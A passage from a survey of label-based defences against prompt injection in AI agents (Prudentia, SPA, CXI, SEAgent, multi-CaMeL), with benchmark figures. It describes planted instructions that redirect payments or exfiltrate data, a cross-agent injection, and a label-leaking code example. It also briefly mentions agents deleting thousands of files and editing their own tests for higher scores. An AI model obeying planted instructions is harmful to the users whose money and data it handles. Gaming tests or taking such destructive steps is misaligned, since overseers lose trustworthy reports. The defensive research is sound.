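Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that figures like those in the table exaggerate how much labels limit agents. The figures compare an agent that may never break a rule with an unprotected agent that needs no permission for anything. Real agents usually ask a person before consequential actions, and labels can show when asking is unnecessary.

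Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planning model the rules and letting it ask the user to endorse data. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than earlier designs and completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when nobody was available to help.

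These tests assumed that the user would approve every request in a harmless task, so they don't measure how well people spot bad requests. Endorsing a whole email is also riskier than approving one action, because if the user overlooks an instruction near the end, the agent will treat it as trusted.

### SPA: checking the whole plan first

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, requires the planning model to write a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then works out the label of every value in the plan, including values that don't exist yet, and compares these labels with each tool's rules. If a step depends on a condition, the checker examines both branches and treats everything in them as influenced by the data in the condition. SPA rejects an unsafe plan before it can change anything, and doesn't let the model revise it, since an attacker might be able to exploit repeated attempts.

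SPA also carries labels from one request to the next. It stores each result with its label and a description. In the earlier invoice example, Tuesday's planning model would receive the description of Monday's result, "payment details from the supplier's invoice", but not the account number or the malicious instruction. If the plan uses the stored number, the number keeps its original untrusted label, so a payment tool that requires trusted inputs will reject it.

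The tests, from August 2026, used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

| Test | Labels checked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | no | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo | yes | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo split into several requests | no | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo split into several requests | yes | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Without label checks, only four of the original benchmark's 949 attacks succeeded. Adding the checks stopped those four but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half, mainly because many ordinary tasks involve acting on outside information.

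The benchmark is mostly a poor test of labels, so the tradeoff may be better than these results suggest. Its attacks are mainly instructions planted in tool results, which can't change a plan that SPA has already fixed. Labels are most useful against a false value in a correct plan, such as the attacker's account number. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is also a weak test of threats that persist between requests.

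### Context-to-Execution Integrity: informing without authorising

Declaring a whole document trustworthy is a crude way to let an agent use one fact from it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposed a narrower kind of endorsement. Its system, CXI, lets an agent read any text, but text that an attacker could have written can't by itself authorise an action. For example, an agent may use an error log to find which file caused a failure, but the log can't authorise a command on the company's production database.

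CXI divides each tool call into fields and treats fields such as the recipient, file path and approval status as protected. A value from untrusted text can enter a protected field only through a "typed release", in which trusted code checks the value and approves it for that one field. In Ana's case, the code could look up the account number in the company's supplier register. If the number matched, CXI would allow it as the recipient of the payment, but the email still couldn't mark the payment as approved.

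The payment also needs a separate permission that the agent can use only once, so the email can't trigger a second payment to the same valid account. CXI ties all these approvals to a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact action, so they no longer apply if the action changes after the check.

Code needs different treatment because a useful fix often depends on an untrusted bug report. For an edit to a release script, CXI checks the exact change, including the starting version, the file paths, and the old and new contents. CXI then ensures that the agent makes only that change. If the check wrongly accepts a harmful edit, CXI will still carry it out.

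In tests from July 2026, coding agents using CXI safely completed 231 of 400 tasks (58%), and no unauthorised action got through. In 73 of the other cases, CXI couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 the change wasn't authorised, and in 35 the agent made an authorised change that didn't complete the task. Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 AgentDojo episodes across six setups with different defences. Of these, 199 (28%) ended in safe completion, but that figure combines all six setups, so it isn't CXI's own completion rate.

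Someone has to write the rules for each field, and mistakes are easy to make. An audit of Santos-Grueiro's policies for 24 kinds of action found 18 problems. Some policies accepted approval written in ordinary prose, and others failed to mark content that could change how software behaves. He fixed the policies before the final evaluation, but a typical company might not audit its rules as carefully.

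### Mandatory access control with labels on tools

Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to every program, whatever the program's owner prefers. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a mandatory access control system for agents. It labels tools, databases and other agents instead of individual values. A tool's labels cover whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its effects are, and how private and trustworthy its results are.

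While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others. Its main rule blocks a call if there is a path

untrusted external tool → … → tool that writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity

This is simple to check, but it doesn't track individual values. If the email tool counts as untrusted and external, SEAgent will block Ana's payment after the agent reads the email, even if she typed the account number herself.

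In January 2026, Ji and colleagues reported that SEAgent cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39% to zero, but they measured its usefulness on other benchmarks. On API-Bank, a set of tool-use tasks, SEAgent's accuracy was 75% for tasks with one tool, 71% with two and 68% with three or more, compared with 70%, 79% and 63% for an unprotected agent. It wrongly blocked only two harmless tasks. A further test, with teams of agents, used no labels or policies. The results therefore don't show how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent would block, and many of those tasks involve acting on outside text.

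Both wrongly blocked tasks involved looking something up on Wikipedia and then recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggested that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these errors. It would also let a stranger's text influence health records, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. When correct labels block legitimate tasks, people have a reason to label untrusted sources as trusted.

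### Where labels get lost

Labels help only where the system tracks them. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read job applications from a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated the other two. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

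The coordinating agent correctly handled the summary as untrusted data, but then included it in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan, even though none of the agents had broken its own rules.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In an October 2026 test on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The weakness was therefore real but rarely mattered in this benchmark. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

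Labels can also get lost inside a single program. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses a leak like this one, where the bank balance is secret:

```
rich = True
low = True
if balance > threshold: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `low` to false and CaMeL labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `rich` keeps its public label. Its value now reveals that the balance is high, but the rules still allow the email. A tracker with the same gap in its integrity labels could let an untrusted email determine a value that is still labeled trusted.

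### When the text persuades the user

The definition of noninterference holds the user's instructions fixed, but untrusted text can change what the user asks for. Suppose Ana's agent shows her a summary that says the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. She types, "Pay £1,200 to that account", and copies in the number. Her message is trusted, so the payment passes every label check even though the attacker chose the recipient.

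Santos-Grueiro accepts that copied text can influence people outside CXI's control. CXI treats such text as untrusted if software later reads it again, but it cannot detect when a user's own instruction began as an attacker's suggestion. Costa and colleagues excluded some attacks from their count of successes because those attacks only altered the text an agent produced, without changing its actions or leaking data. This is reasonable for measuring control over the agent, but it leaves out the attacks most likely to mislead Ana.

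SPA can apply integrity rules to what it shows the user, replacing anything that breaks them with a redaction mark. A strict rule would protect Ana, but it would also stop the agent from summarising her email. A more practical option is to show the source next to the account number and ask her to check the number against the supplier register. For payments to a new account, a program could do that check instead, even when the user typed the number.

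### How the designs divide their effort

Most of these designs protect both secrecy and integrity, but integrity gets at least as much attention. SPA applies Bell-LaPadula's rules to secrecy and Biba's to integrity, and its integrity checks caused most of the lost tasks. FIDES has rules for both, but in the AgentDojo tests it hid data from the planning model only because the data was untrusted. Three of SEAgent's four basic rules protect integrity, and the fourth stops private data from leaving by email. CXI deals only with whether an action is properly authorized.

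CaMeL covers integrity and confidentiality more evenly, since it records both where data came from and who may read it. Prudentia lets users endorse untrusted data but not declare secret data public, because Kolluri and colleagues thought that decision depended too much on the situation. This branch of research therefore doesn't neglect write access.

Integrity labels focus on one cause of bad writes, which is text from outsiders. Costa and colleagues note that a model can misread a request even when all its data is trusted, and Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to. In the case of the 48,218 deleted files, the developer's request and the project's own files would probably all have counted as trusted, in which case integrity labels would have allowed the deletion. They would also do little to stop an agent from editing its own tests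 to get a higher score, since an agent can do this without any outside influence.
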